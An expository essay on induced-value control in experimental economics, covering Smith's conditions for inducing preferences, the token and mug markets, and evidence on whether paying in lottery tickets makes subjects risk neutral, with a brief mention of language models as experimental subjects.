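# Failures of Induced-Value Control in Economics Experiments, and What They Imply for Language Models

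## How experimenters assign preferences by paying for choices

Experimental economists use a method called induced value to give their subjects preferences. The experimenter hands out objects with no use of their own, such as cards or tokens, and promises to pay cash for them by a stated rule. If the experimenter will buy a card back for 10 dollars, the card is worth 10 dollars to anyone who wants money, whatever else they like. The economist Vernon Smith set out the reasoning in two papers that much of laboratory economics still relies on, *Experimental economics* (1976) and *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982).

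Paying for choices does not always give participants the preferences the experimenter intended. People bring their own preferences, which economists call homegrown, such as resentment of an unfair split or a desire to win. They also differ in how much they dislike risk, and some misread the rules. Researchers now give the same tasks to language models, programs that write text in reply to text, but the payoff is usually a number in the instructions that nobody will pay.

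### The problem of unseen preferences

An economic theory of markets predicts what people will do from what they want and the rules they trade under. Smith's Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), calls the wants the "environment" and the rules the "institution". An experimenter can set the rules but cannot observe what people want.

Suppose a researcher opens a market in real apples, and the price settles at 80 cents instead of the dollar the researcher predicted from theory. The theory may be wrong, or the buyers may have valued apples less than the researcher assumed. In the second case, the error came from a bad guess about preferences, and the result did not test the theory. More data from the same market will not show which explanation is right, because any price is consistent with some set of preferences.

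Smith stopped guessing subjects' values and assigned them instead. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) points out that shares, bonds and banknotes get their value the same way experimental tokens do, from what the holder can claim with them. A subject with no right to cash in a token has as little reason to buy it as an investor would have to buy Chrysler stock that carried no claim on Chrysler.

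### From a payment rule to a preference

Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, gives the derivation in a few lines. Let a be an action open to the subject and M(a) the money that the experimenter pays for it. Let u(M) be the subject's utility for money, which the experimenter does not know. Assume that u increases with M, and that the subject cares about nothing in the action except the money. Then for any two actions a and b,

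u(M(a)) > u(M(b)) exactly when M(a) > M(b).

The subject therefore ranks the actions in the same order as M. The experimenter wrote M and so knows the ranking without knowing u. An extra dollar means more to a poor subject than to a well-off one, but both prefer nine dollars to eight.

The experimenter assigns the subject's trade-offs as well as the order of their preferences. If an action has two parts, x and y, the subject will give up y for x at the rate (u′ · ∂M/∂x) / (u′ · ∂M/∂y). The unknown u′ cancels, so the rate depends only on M, which the experimenter sets.

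Extending this method to a market takes only a card for a buyer and a card for a seller. The buyer's card lists the 10 dollars the experimenter will pay for one unit of an unnamed good, and the seller's card lists the 4 dollars it costs to supply one. If they trade at price P, the buyer earns 10 − P and the seller earns P − 4. At a price of 7 dollars each earns 3, while at 9 the buyer earns 1 and the seller earns 5. Any price between 4 and 10 leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to 6.

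If a second buyer with a value of 6 dollars and a second seller with a cost of 8 dollars join the market, standard theory predicts one trade, between the first buyer and the first seller, at a price from 6 to 8 dollars. The total gain is again 6 dollars. If instead the 6-dollar buyer trades with the 4-dollar seller and the 10-dollar buyer trades with the 8-dollar seller, each pair gains 2 dollars. The total gain is then 4 of a possible 6 dollars, an efficiency of 67 percent. Efficiency can be calculated here, unlike in the apple example, because the experimenter assigned the values and costs.

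Cox and Sadiraj report in *Incentives*, a handbook chapter, that such markets come close to 100 percent efficiency within a few repetitions under the double auction, in which buyers and sellers freely call out bids and offers.

### Four conditions

The derivation is short because it assumes a good deal, and Smith's 1982 paper turned the assumptions into conditions that an experiment should meet. (Cox and Sadiraj note that Smith credited three of them, all but the first, to the economist Louis Wilde.)

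*Nonsatiation* means that subjects always prefer more of the reward to less. Cash easily meets this condition, but it is less clear that points that buy nothing do. Smith (1976), in a passage quoted in Gneezy's *Experimental methods* (2026), acknowledges that role-playing instructions often work well enough in simple tasks, but calls the values they create "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs".

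*Saliency* means that the subject's choices determine the reward, by a rule the subject understands. A fee for turning up is not salient, because it is the same whatever the subject does.

*Dominance* means that the reward outweighs every other cost or benefit the subject attaches to the choice. Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, expresses this as v₀ > vₐ + δ, where v₀ is the reward for the choice that the theory predicts, vₐ is the reward for some other choice, and δ is the subjective cost of making the predicted choice instead of the other. If a wrong answer costs the subject three cents and the right one takes effort the subject values at five cents, a wrong answer is no evidence against the theory. Because nobody observes δ, Harrison advises experimenters to report the range of δ over which a design still works and let readers judge whether that range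 is plausible.

Cox and Sadiraj describe an experiment by Cox and the economist David Grether that illustrates the effect δ can have. Subjects held a gamble with a top prize of 16 dollars. A clock showed a price for it that started at 16 dollars and fell by five cents a second, and the price at which a subject left the auction was taken as their minimum selling price. The price took about four minutes to fall to the gamble's average payoff of 3.85 dollars. Many subjects playing for imaginary money left early, presumably to get it over with, and so seemed to value the gamble very highly. Subjects playing for real money waited, and their prices agreed with their other choices.

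*Privacy* means that subjects know only their own payoffs, so they can hardly envy or pity anyone else. Smith tried a severe test in which every buyer has the same value, every seller has the same cost, and one side has more units to trade than the other. In theory, the side with fewer units gets the whole gain from trade. According to Cox and Sadiraj, markets with private values stay highly efficient even under these conditions, at least when the experimenter adds a small commission per trade. When the experimenter makes the values and costs public, prices do not readily reach the predicted level.

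Healy's slides list a fifth item, parallelism, which concerns whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. Whether experimenters succeed in assigning preferences does not depend on it.

In his 1980 chapter, Smith states as a general precept that decision makers have "multidimensional values which attach nonmonetary subjective cost or value" to the process of deciding, to the end result, and to the rewards of other people. The conditions are meant to keep those values small or stop them from affecting choices. Some of these values do no harm, because they favor the same choices as the pay does. For example, enjoying profit for its own sake pushes a subject to earn more.

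Gneezy thinks the standard theory still largely ignores how pay interacts with the motives people already have. In an experiment he ran with Aldo Rustichini, subjects who were paid a small amount for answering IQ questions did worse than those who were paid nothing for answering. If pay can weaken a motive as well as compete with it, dominance requires more than paying enough to outweigh δ. Gneezy also prints objections from colleagues. Dan Friedman objects that experimental economists do not believe their subjects care only about money. James Cox argues that a model has failed if it fails in a laboratory experiment with induced values, which is fair provided the experiment did induce those values.

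### Why gambles are harder

Everything so far concerns sure outcomes, where it is enough that u increases. Once chance enters, the shape of u matters as well.

Suppose an experimenter offers subjects either 9 dollars for certain or a coin toss that pays 20 dollars or nothing. A risk-neutral subject, who ranks gambles only by their average payoff, takes the toss because it pays 10 dollars on average. A subject whose utility is the square root of the money takes the 9 dollars, because the toss has an expected utility of ½ · √20, about 2.24, while the sure 9 dollars has a utility of √9 = 3. The two subjects choose differently under the same payment rule, even though utility increases with money for both.

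A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a subject finds exactly as good as the gamble. The toss has a certainty equivalent of 10 dollars for the risk-neutral subject, 5 dollars for the square-root subject, and a little over 14 dollars for a subject whose utility is the square of the money. The experimenter has fixed the order of the amounts 0, 9 and 20, but the choice depends on how far apart they are on the subject's own utility scale.

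Risk preferences affect choices in any task with an uncertain outcome, not only in explicit bets. Consider a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the bid. A bidder holds a card worth 10 dollars and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A bid of b wins with probability b/10 and then earns 10 − b. A risk-neutral bidder maximises (10 − b) · b/10 and bids 5 dollars. A bidder whose utility is the square root of earnings maximises √(10 − b) · b/10 and bids 6.67 dollars. The card is worth 10 dollars to both types of bidder, as the experimenter intended, but that value alone does not determine the bid.

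However, the curvature of a subject's utility function doesn't affect choices when a task has only two possible payoffs, because every subject who prefers the better payoff wants the highest chance of it. Experimenters rely on this when they pay subjects in lottery tickets for a single prize, the standard remedy for unknown risk attitudes.

### Tokens and mugs

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) is the best-known source for a case where the assignment worked, with a homegrown preference for comparison. It tests the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. The researchers expected the effect for ordinary goods but not for tokens, which people hold only to exchange for cash.

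In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students traded tokens in three successive markets. Each student's form listed what the token was worth to that student, "because the experimenter will give you this much money for it". Values ranged from $0.25 to $8.75. Students then marked whether they would trade at each price on a list. The theory predicted 11 trades in each market. The students made 12, 11 and 10 trades, at exactly the predicted prices.

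Then the experimenters gave every other student a coffee mug that sold for 6 dollars at the university bookstore, and ran four more markets under the same trading rules. Because the mugs were assigned by chance, about half should have been traded. Only 20 percent of the expected trades took place, and the median seller wanted more than twice what the median buyer would pay. The difference persisted through four rounds of practice. Over the first four experiments, token markets reached 91 percent of predicted volume, while markets for goods reached 31 percent.

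The tokens show that assigned values can govern behaviour closely. They also act as a control for the mugs, because confusing forms or the bother of trading should have disrupted the token markets too. Some researchers have questioned whether this control rules out those explanations. Cox and Sadiraj report that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared when Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained subjects thoroughly in the pricing procedure, and the dispute has continued since.

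In the third and fourth experiments, the token values were hypothetical, with no cash behind them, but students still made 36 trades where the theory predicted 43.5. In a fifth experiment, also with hypothetical values, they made 29 of the 31 predicted trades. Money was therefore not strictly necessary. The students, mostly from economics and business, were comparing two numbers on a form and had no other reason to want or keep a token. A stated value can evidently steer people when they have no competing preference. The mugs were a harder case because the students had their own feelings about them.

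### Three kinds of failure

In the auction, if the experimenter observes a bid of $6.67 where risk neutrality implies $5, at least three different kinds of subject could have made it.

- **Curvature in the value of the reward.** The subject wants only the money and understands the rules, but has the square-root utility.
- **Other motives beside the reward.** The subject is risk neutral but likes to win, and counts winning as worth an extra 3.33 dollars. The best bid is then (10 + 3.33)/2, which is again 6.67.
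- **A reward rule the subject misreads.** The subject is risk neutral and indifferent to winning, but believes that the winner pays only three quarters of the bid. The best bid under that rule is 6.67 too.

A theorist who assumes that the payment rule determines subjects' preferences will record all three as the same violation. *Method in Experiment* (Smith, 2002) lists "adequate" payoffs and "clear" instructions among the hidden assumptions of any such test.

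The second group is the most varied. It includes fairness, boredom, curiosity, spite and the experimenter demand effect, in which subjects guess what the experimenter hopes to see and behave that way.

Subjects can misread an experiment even when the assigned value is simple. Timothy Cason and Plott, in work that Cox and Sadiraj summarise, gave subjects a card that they could exchange for 2 dollars and asked for a selling price. The procedure then drew a price at random, and a subject whose asking price was no higher than the draw sold at the drawn price. Under that rule the best answer is 2 dollars, whatever the range of the draw, yet asking prices rose with the top of the range. The choices of 111 of the 244 subjects suggested that they mistook the procedure for an ordinary auction in which sellers receive what they ask. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had also used a random price in their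 fifth experiment, the one with 29 trades out of 31, but they ran it in small tutorial groups so that everyone would follow the instructions.

Economists usually respond to a loss of control first by raising the pay, but this does not help equally in the three cases. Suppose every amount in the auction is multiplied by ten, so that the card is worth 100 dollars and the rival bids up to 100. The subject who likes winning now bids 51.67, close to the risk-neutral 50, as long as the pleasure of winning is still worth 3.33. The square-root bidder and the subject who has the payment rule wrong both bid 66.67. Cox and Sadiraj observe that larger stakes may persuade a careless subject to reread the instructions but do little for one who doesn't know they are mistaken.

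## Paying in lottery tickets to make people risk neutral

The binary lottery procedure makes every task end in one of two payoffs, so the curvature of a subject's utility no longer matters. The experimenter pays in tickets, say up to 100, and each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize. A subject who has earned 72 tickets rolls two ten-sided dice and wins on any number up to 72. If the procedure works, subjects are risk neutral in tickets, however they feel about gambling for money.

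### From tickets to risk neutrality

Call the prize H and the fallback L. The fallback is what a losing subject takes home, often nothing. A subject who wins with probability p has an expected utility of

p · u(H) + (1 − p) · u(L) = u(L) + p · [u(H) − u(L)].

The experimenter does not know u(H) or u(L), but both are fixed for any one subject, and the bracket is positive as long as the subject prefers H to L. Expected utility therefore rises linearly with p. The curvature of u between L and H has no effect, because no subject ever receives an amount between them.

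Now suppose the subject gambles for tickets, with a chance q of getting t₁ tickets and a chance 1 − q of getting t₂. The overall chance of the prize is

P = [q · t₁ + (1 − q) · t₂] / 100,

which is the average number of tickets divided by 100. Whichever gamble has the higher average also has the higher expected utility.

In *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, Oechssler and Sofianos (2019) had participants in Heidelberg choose one of four lotteries. A coin toss determined how many tickets the chosen lottery gave them, and each ticket carried a one percent chance of winning 5 euros.

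| Lottery | Tickets on heads | Tickets on tails | Average tickets | Overall chance of 5 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38% |
| 2 | 52 | 28 | 40 | 40% |
| 3 | 72 | 16 | 44 | 44% |
| 4 | 84 | 0 | 42 | 42% |

If the numbers were amounts of money, the menu would sort people by their attitude to risk. Cautious people would take lottery 1 or 2, risk-neutral people lottery 3, and people who enjoy risk lottery 4. With tickets, everyone should take lottery 3, because it gives the highest chance of winning, ½ · 72 + ½ · 16 = 44 percent. Every lottery ends in 5 euros or nothing, so the seemingly safe 38 tickets are also a gamble. A subject who takes them lowers their chance of winning by six percentage points and gets nothing in return.

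This argument used expected utility, but two weaker assumptions are enough. The first, monotonicity, is that the subject prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. The second, reduction of compound lotteries, is that the subject treats a gamble over gambles as a single gamble with the same overall chances. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, give the example of a coin toss for 10 dollars or 2 dollars, followed by double or nothing. A subject who satisfies reduction treats this as a quarter chance of 20 dollars, a quarter chance of 4 dollars and a half chance of nothing, and does not care about the order of the tosses.

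Reduction turns lottery 3 into a 44 percent chance of 5 euros and lottery 1 into a 38 percent chance. By monotonicity, the subject then prefers lottery 3. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) point out in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* that someone who distorts probabilities, treating a chance P as if it were some other number w(P), still picks the largest P, provided that w rises with P and the subject reduces the lottery before applying w.

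### Beliefs, bargains and auctions

The procedure comes from work on measuring beliefs. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith suggested testing how strongly people believe something by finding the odds at which they will bet on it. When the bets are for money, the odds people accept depend on their dislike of risk as well as on their beliefs. Oechssler and Sofianos credit Smith with the first proposal to pay in tickets instead.

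In their paper on subjective probabilities, Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a subject reports the percentage chance of an event and a scoring rule awards points based on how close the report is to the outcome. A report of 30 earns 51 points if the event happens and 91 if it does not, while a report of 50 earns 75 either way. Risk-averse people are drawn toward 50 because its payoff is certain. A moderately risk-averse subject who thinks the event is 30 percent likely does best to report 34 if the points are dollars, but 30 if they are lottery tickets. Reporting 30 earns 0.3 · 51 + 0.7 · 91 = 79 tickets on average.

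Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf arrived at the same procedure independently in 1979, while trying to test John Nash's theory of bargaining. Nash predicted that two bargainers will agree on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, measured in utility relative to having no agreement. Suppose they are dividing 100 dollars, and one is risk neutral while the other's utility is the square root of the money. If the risk-neutral bargainer gets x, the product is x · √(100 − x), which is largest at x = 66.67. If both are risk neutral, the theory predicts 50 dollars each. An experimenter therefore needs to know both utility functions to tell whether an even split confirms the theory.

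Earlier experimenters had assumed that utility equals money. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1975 experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen in which pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one student and 2 cents each to the other. All ten pairs agreed to give 40 chips to the first student and 20 to the second, so that each got 40 cents. Nash's theory predicts 30 chips each if utility equals money, but a defender of the theory could blame that assumption for the wrong prediction.

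With tickets, the experimenter doesn't need the assumption. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so the experimenter can set u(L) = 0 and u(H) = 1 for each bargainer, which makes a bargainer's utility equal to the chance of winning. Nash's product becomes p₁ · p₂. If the bargainers divide all the tickets, this product is largest when each has half, even when their prizes or attitudes to risk differ.

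In the 1979 experiment, pairs of players bargained over the tickets by typing messages to each other through computer terminals. Each player had a personal prize, and both got nothing if they failed to agree in time. They played four games. In two of them, each player's prize was $1. In the other two, the prize was $1.25 for player 1 and $3.75 for player 2. In one game of each kind, player 2 could receive at most 60 percent of the tickets. Nash's theory predicts an even split of the tickets in all four games.

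Players who knew only their own prize came close to that prediction, with their shares differing by 2.5 percentage points or less on average in every game. Among players who knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got more tickets. The average gap was 34.6 points without the 60 percent cap and 21.6 points with it. Giving both players the same expected money would have required splitting the tickets 75 to 25, a gap of 50 points.

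If the tickets made players risk neutral, risk attitudes can't explain why knowing the prizes mattered. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, suspected that the information changed what each player expected the other to accept. The even splits are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only 8 uninformed pairs, against 11 informed ones. Roth and Malouf also acknowledge that uninformed players may simply have split whatever they were bargaining over in half, for reasons unrelated to Nash's theory.

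When four bidders compete in a sealed-bid auction and draw their values evenly from a range that starts at zero, risk-neutral bidders should each bid three quarters of their value, but people usually bid more. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* (Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut, 2008) sets out two explanations that paying in lottery tickets could help to separate. Risk aversion makes the excess grow with the bidder's value, while enjoying winning for its own sake raises bids even when the value is low. Paying in tickets should remove only the excess that comes from risk aversion.

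Even in theory, tickets deal only with the curvature of utility, as the auction for the 10-dollar card shows. The bidder faces one rival, who bids anywhere from 0 to 10. If the experimenter converts each dollar of profit into ten tickets, a bid of b gives an overall chance of the prize of (b/10) · (10 − b)/10, which is highest at b = 5 for any utility function. The square-root bidder should therefore lower the bid from 6.67 to 5. But the bidder who believes that the winner pays three quarters of the bid should stay at 6.67, and the one who likes to win still has a reason to bid above 5.

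### Choosing a risk attitude for the subject

Berg, Daley and colleagues (1986), in *Controlling Preferences for Lotteries on Units of Experimental Exchange*, generalised the procedure so that experimenters could "decree beforehand" what attitude to risk their subjects would have. Subjects earn points, and the experimenter converts the points into a chance of the prize by a rule p = V(points). Expected utility is then

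u(L) + V(points) · [u(H) − u(L)],

so subjects should behave as if V were their own utility function for points. Paying one ticket per point is the special case where V is a straight line.

The 2008 chapter by Berg and colleagues uses the rule V = (points/2)², where V is the chance of winning the prize and a subject can earn up to 2 points. One point for certain gives a 25 percent chance. A coin toss for 2 points or nothing gives a 50 percent chance, because 2 points guarantee the prize and 0 points rule it out. A subject who wants the prize should therefore take the toss, and would demand 1.41 points to give it up, even if the same person would never gamble for money. An experimenter who wants cautious subjects can use V = √(points/2) instead. One certain point then gives a 71 percent chance while the toss still gives 50 percent, so the toss is worth only half a point.

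The rule can take almost any form, as long as it produces probabilities between 0 and 1. An economist could therefore study, for example, how prices behave in a market where every trader seeks risk. In long experiments, early winnings might also change a subject's attitude to later gambles. The method should avoid this problem because its derivation doesn't depend on the subject's wealth.

Berg and colleagues call the procedure "incontrovertible" in theory but treat whether it works in practice as an open question. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) found in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* that tickets took subjects further from risk neutrality than money did, but Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) found in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* that tickets moved subjects towards it.

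### Subjects who take the lottery one stage at a time

Reduction is more demanding than monotonicity. In their second task, Oechssler and Sofianos used a list of ten choices that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury designed to measure attitudes to risk. Each row offers a safe option, which gives 40 or 32 tickets, and a risky one, which gives 77 or 2. For both options, the chance of the higher number is 10 percent in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points with each row. Anyone who wants the most tickets on average should take the safe option in the first four rows and the risky one from the fifth on.

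To reduce this task completely to a single lottery, a subject would have to multiply probabilities across four stages. A coin toss decided which of the two tasks counted, a die picked the row, another roll determined the number of tickets, and two more dice determined whether the tickets won 5 euros.

In the fifth row, each option pays its higher or lower number of tickets with equal chance. The safe option averages (40 + 32)/2 = 36 tickets and the risky one (77 + 2)/2 = 39.5. A subject who doesn't reduce the two stages to one overall chance of winning might first decide what each number of tickets is worth, and only then consider the even chance of getting one number or the other. In the paper on reduction, Harrison and colleagues describe a version of this procedure from the economist Uzi Segal. The subject replaces each later lottery with its certainty equivalent, and so discards the probabilities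 needed to calculate the overall chance.

Working in stages does no harm to a subject who takes probabilities at face value. If winning 5 euros has a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0, the options come out at 0.36 and 0.395, exactly as they would after reduction. Trouble starts when the subject also distorts probabilities. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a widely used formula for such distortion:

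w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

A γ of 1 means no distortion, and their estimate for gains was 0.61. For 40 tickets, p is 0.40, so 0.40^0.61 = 0.572 and 0.60^0.61 = 0.732, which add up to 1.304. Raising 1.304 to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.545, and 0.572 / 1.545 = 0.370. The same calculation gives the other chances in the fifth row.

| Actual chance | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
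| Weight w | 0.081 | 0.329 | 0.370 | 0.421 | 0.583 |

The subject therefore values 77 tickets at 0.583 and 2 tickets at 0.081. At the earlier stage, the better number of tickets gets the weight for an even chance, 0.421, and the worse number gets the remaining 0.579. The two options are worth

safe: 0.421 · 0.370 + 0.579 · 0.329 = 0.156 + 0.190 = 0.346

risky: 0.421 · 0.583 + 0.579 · 0.081 = 0.245 + 0.047 = 0.292.

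The subject takes the safe option and gives up 3.5 tickets on average. An observer would probably attribute this to risk aversion, but the calculation doesn't involve the subject's utility for money. If the same subject reduced each option to a single probability of winning before weighting it, they would compare w(0.36) = 0.350 with w(0.395) = 0.367 and choose the risky option. The choice reverses only if the subject both distorts probabilities and fails to reduce.

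The example doesn't depend on the exact value of 0.61. When γ is 0.8, the subject still prefers the safe option, by 0.373 to 0.362, but at 0.9 the subject switches to the risky one.

With γ back at 0.61, the subject would choose the safe option through the seventh row, where it yields 16.9 fewer tickets on average than the risky one. On the menu of four lotteries, however, the same subject would value the lotteries at 0.360, 0.359, 0.366 and 0.271, and so pick lottery 3, as the theory predicts everyone will. The subject would look risk averse in the first task and risk neutral in the second, so a single "correct" choice is poor evidence that the procedure has worked.

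How often people fail to reduce compound lotteries may depend on the experiment's design. Harrison and colleagues found such failures when subjects made 40 choices and one was picked for payment, but none when subjects made only one choice.

### Subjects who treat tickets as money

Some subjects may not think about the prize at all. A choice between 38 tickets and a coin toss for 72 or 16 looks much like a choice about money, and a person might answer it as if the tickets were euros.

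Suppose a subject applies the square-root utility to the tickets themselves. The four lotteries on the menu are then worth

- lottery 1: √38 = 6.16
- lottery 2: ½ · (√52 + √28) = 6.25
- lottery 3: ½ · (√72 + √16) = 6.24
- lottery 4: ½ · (√84 + √0) = 4.58

This subject narrowly prefers lottery 2, accepting a 40 percent chance of the prize when a 44 percent chance was available. In the fifth Holt-Laury row, the subject values the safe option at 5.99 and the risky one at 5.09, and so chooses the safe one there too. The subject does not distort probabilities, but is risk averse over the tickets, which were supposed to neutralise risk aversion.

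If many people did this, paying in tickets would produce the same pattern of choices as paying in money. Oechssler and Sofianos found similar patterns when they compared their results with earlier studies in the same laboratory, although they do not offer this explanation. Habits formed with money could have a similar effect. Berg and colleagues report that bidders who had already bid for dollars in auctions kept overbidding much as before when the pay changed to tickets.

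A curved conversion rule can distinguish the two kinds of subject. Suppose the rule is again V = (points/2)², and subjects choose between one certain point and a coin toss for 2 points or nothing. A subject who applies the square root to the points and ignores the rule values the certain point at 1 and the toss at 0.71, so takes the certain point. A subject who distorts probabilities one stage at a time values the certain point at w(0.25) = 0.291 and the toss at 0.421, so takes the toss, as the experimenter intended. In the 1986 experiment by Berg and colleagues, subjects under a risk-seeking rule chose riskier bets than subjects under a risk-averse one, so at least some of them must have considered the prize and not only the points.

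## Whether lottery tickets worked

The procedure showed early promise in a 1986 experiment by Berg and colleagues, which gave some subjects a risk-averse conversion rule and others a risk-seeking one. Both groups chose between pairs of bets with the same average number of points but different spreads. *Experimental Development of Sealed-bid Auction Theory* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1985) reports that 88.3 percent of the choices matched the predictions, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing.

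Subjects also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. On average, the risk-seeking group asked for more than a bet's average payoff and the risk-averse group asked for less, especially when the possible payoffs were far apart. But prices varied a lot, and the risk-averse group's prices tended to be too high for the risk attitude the experimenters had assigned. Under the rule V = √(points/2), for example, the lowest selling price for a coin toss that pays 2 points or nothing should be 0.5 points. The toss pays 1 point on average, so a subject who asks for 0.7 points is cautious, but less cautious than the rule requires.

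Some of the effect occurs without payment. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* compares subjects who played out their lotteries without pay with subjects who earned money from them. The unpaid subjects' prices moved towards the assigned risk attitude, but the paid subjects' prices came closer to it.

### Bidding for tickets

Cox, Smith and Walker tested the procedure in a market. Twelve subjects, in groups of four, bid in sealed-bid auctions for cash, then in 20 more where each cent of profit earned one of 1,000 lottery tickets. In their example, a bidder with a value of 8 dollars wins with a bid of 6 dollars and gets 200 tickets, which give a 20 percent chance of winning 7.50 dollars. Losing bidders got 25 cents, as did a winning bidder whose ticket was not drawn.

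Ten of the twelve subjects bid significantly more than the risk-neutral amount when they played for cash. In groups of four, that amount is three quarters of a subject's value. Switching to lottery tickets made only one of those ten bid as if risk neutral. Only six of the twelve changed their bids in the right direction, which is what one would expect if tickets had no effect and bids moved up or down by chance. Eight subjects returned for another 20 auctions, with the same result.

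In a companion experiment, Cox and colleagues paid twelve other subjects 0.02 times the square of their profit in cents, which should make risk-averse bidders bid less. Eight of the twelve did so on average. But this formula pays less than the original profit when that profit is below 50 cents, and more when it is above. A profit of 30 cents pays 18 cents, and a profit of 80 cents pays 128. Subjects lowered their bids when the likely profit was below 50 cents, and tended to bid relatively higher when it was above. Cox and colleagues suspected that subjects were trying to earn at least as much as before. Bids can therefore shift towards risk neutrality on average for a reason that has little to do with risk.

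Lottery tickets are hard to test in auctions, because bids also depend on how bidders judge their chance of winning. Let v be a bidder's value and b the bid. If the three rivals each bid a fixed share of their values, the chance of beating all of them is proportional to b³. The square-root bidder maximises √(v − b) · b³ and bids 6/7 of v. A risk-neutral bidder who underrates the chance of winning by squaring it, so that 50 percent counts as 25 percent, maximises (v − b) · (b³)² and also bids 6/7 of v.

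Tickets should lower the square-root bidder's bid to three quarters of v but leave the other bidder's bid unchanged. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their data could not distinguish between the two explanations, and say they kept risk aversion because it is part of standard theory. If some subjects misjudged their chances of winning, tickets could have worked as intended and still left bids too high.

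Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) raise a related objection in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, that auction tests need strong assumptions about equilibrium, in which every bidder responds as well as possible to the others. The assumption matters less if rivals simply overbid, because three quarters of value remains the best risk-neutral bid whether they bid 75 percent of their values or 90. The prediction does fail if a bidder has wrong beliefs about the chance of winning.

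In their 2008 chapter, Berg and colleagues defended tickets by sorting auction data according to what the bidders had done before. The data came from Glenn Harrison, Thomas Rietz, and *Inducing Risk-Neutral Preferences* (Walker, Smith and Cox, 1990). Each auction had four bidders, and some paid in dollars and others in tickets. Berg and colleagues put the values on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and fitted a line to the amount by which bids exceeded three quarters of value. For risk-neutral bidders, that amount should not grow with value.

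| Pay and earlier experience | Growth in overbidding per 100 units of value |
|---|---|
| Money | 10.7 |
| Tickets, after auctions for money | 11.0 |
| Tickets, no earlier auctions | 5.4 |
| Tickets, after the same kind of auction for tickets | 0.7 |
| Tickets, after second-price auctions for tickets | −1.1 |

The figure for money is almost exactly what bidders with square-root utility would produce, since 6/7 exceeds 3/4 by 10.7 percentage points. Rietz uses the term "hysteresis" for the lasting influence of earlier auctions for money. Hysteresis could explain the poor result of 1985, because all twelve of those subjects had bid for money first.

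The last row of the table concerns auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is to bid their own value, whatever the others do. Rietz suggests that subjects can learn how tickets work in these auctions without also having to figure out a bidding strategy. When subjects then moved to ordinary auctions, they bid close to the risk-neutral prediction.

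So tickets can work in auctions, at least on average and after practice. For newcomers they removed only about half of the growth in overbidding, so an experimenter who uses tickets once, with new subjects, can't assume that the remaining overbidding is unrelated to risk. The pooled lines also didn't settle whether tickets work. Economists whose statistical models allowed for a taste for winning had already concluded that tickets failed to make bidders risk neutral.

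### Tickets against money

Selten and colleagues avoided the problem of rival bidders by having subjects choose between lotteries and value them. They paid one group in money and another in lottery tickets. The money group was not risk neutral, but the ticket group deviated significantly further from risk neutrality.

The difference between the groups grew when subjects could easily look up each lottery's average payoff and its mean absolute deviation, a measure of spread. On the Heidelberg menu of ticket lotteries, for example, lottery 3 has an average of 44 and a deviation of 28, while lottery 1 has an average of 38 and a deviation of 0. A subject who wants the prize should consider only the average. If subjects had made mistakes only because averages are tedious to calculate, this help should have brought the ticket group closer to risk neutrality and reduced the difference between the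 groups.

The wider gap could mean that the money group improved or that the ticket group got worse. Showing subjects a measure of spread may also have encouraged them to worry about spread. But regular patterns in behaviour appeared at least as often under tickets as under money, so subjects paid in tickets were probably not just choosing at random.

*A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions* (Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh, 2006) suggests that tickets feel riskier than money because a single draw after the last decision settles everything. This would not matter to a subject who reduced the whole experiment to a single overall probability of winning, but one who treats the final draw as a separate risk might become more cautious about earning tickets.

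According to Oechssler and Sofianos, experimenters effectively stopped using the procedure after Selten and colleagues published their results. Harrison and colleagues revived it in 2013 with a deliberately simple design. Subjects faced no rivals, and in the most basic version each made only one choice between lotteries, so the experimenters did not have to assume anything about how one choice affects another. Subjects from this population were generally risk averse when the lotteries paid money. When the lotteries paid tickets instead, there was a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. The same happened when subjects made several choices and one of them counted for payment.

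In their related work on beliefs, Harrison and colleagues caution that this success may not extend to other populations or designs. They had removed strategic interaction because it complicates the test, but experimenters often want to study it.

Oechssler and Sofianos then gave 119 people in Heidelberg the two tasks from the previous section: the menu of four lotteries and the Holt-Laury list of ten choices. If tickets had worked perfectly, everyone would have been in the middle row of this table.

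| Choice, read as an attitude to risk | Menu of four lotteries | List of ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 69 (58%) | 81 (74%) |
| Risk neutral | 41 (34%) | 19 (17%) |
| Risk seeking | 9 (8%) | 10 (9%) |

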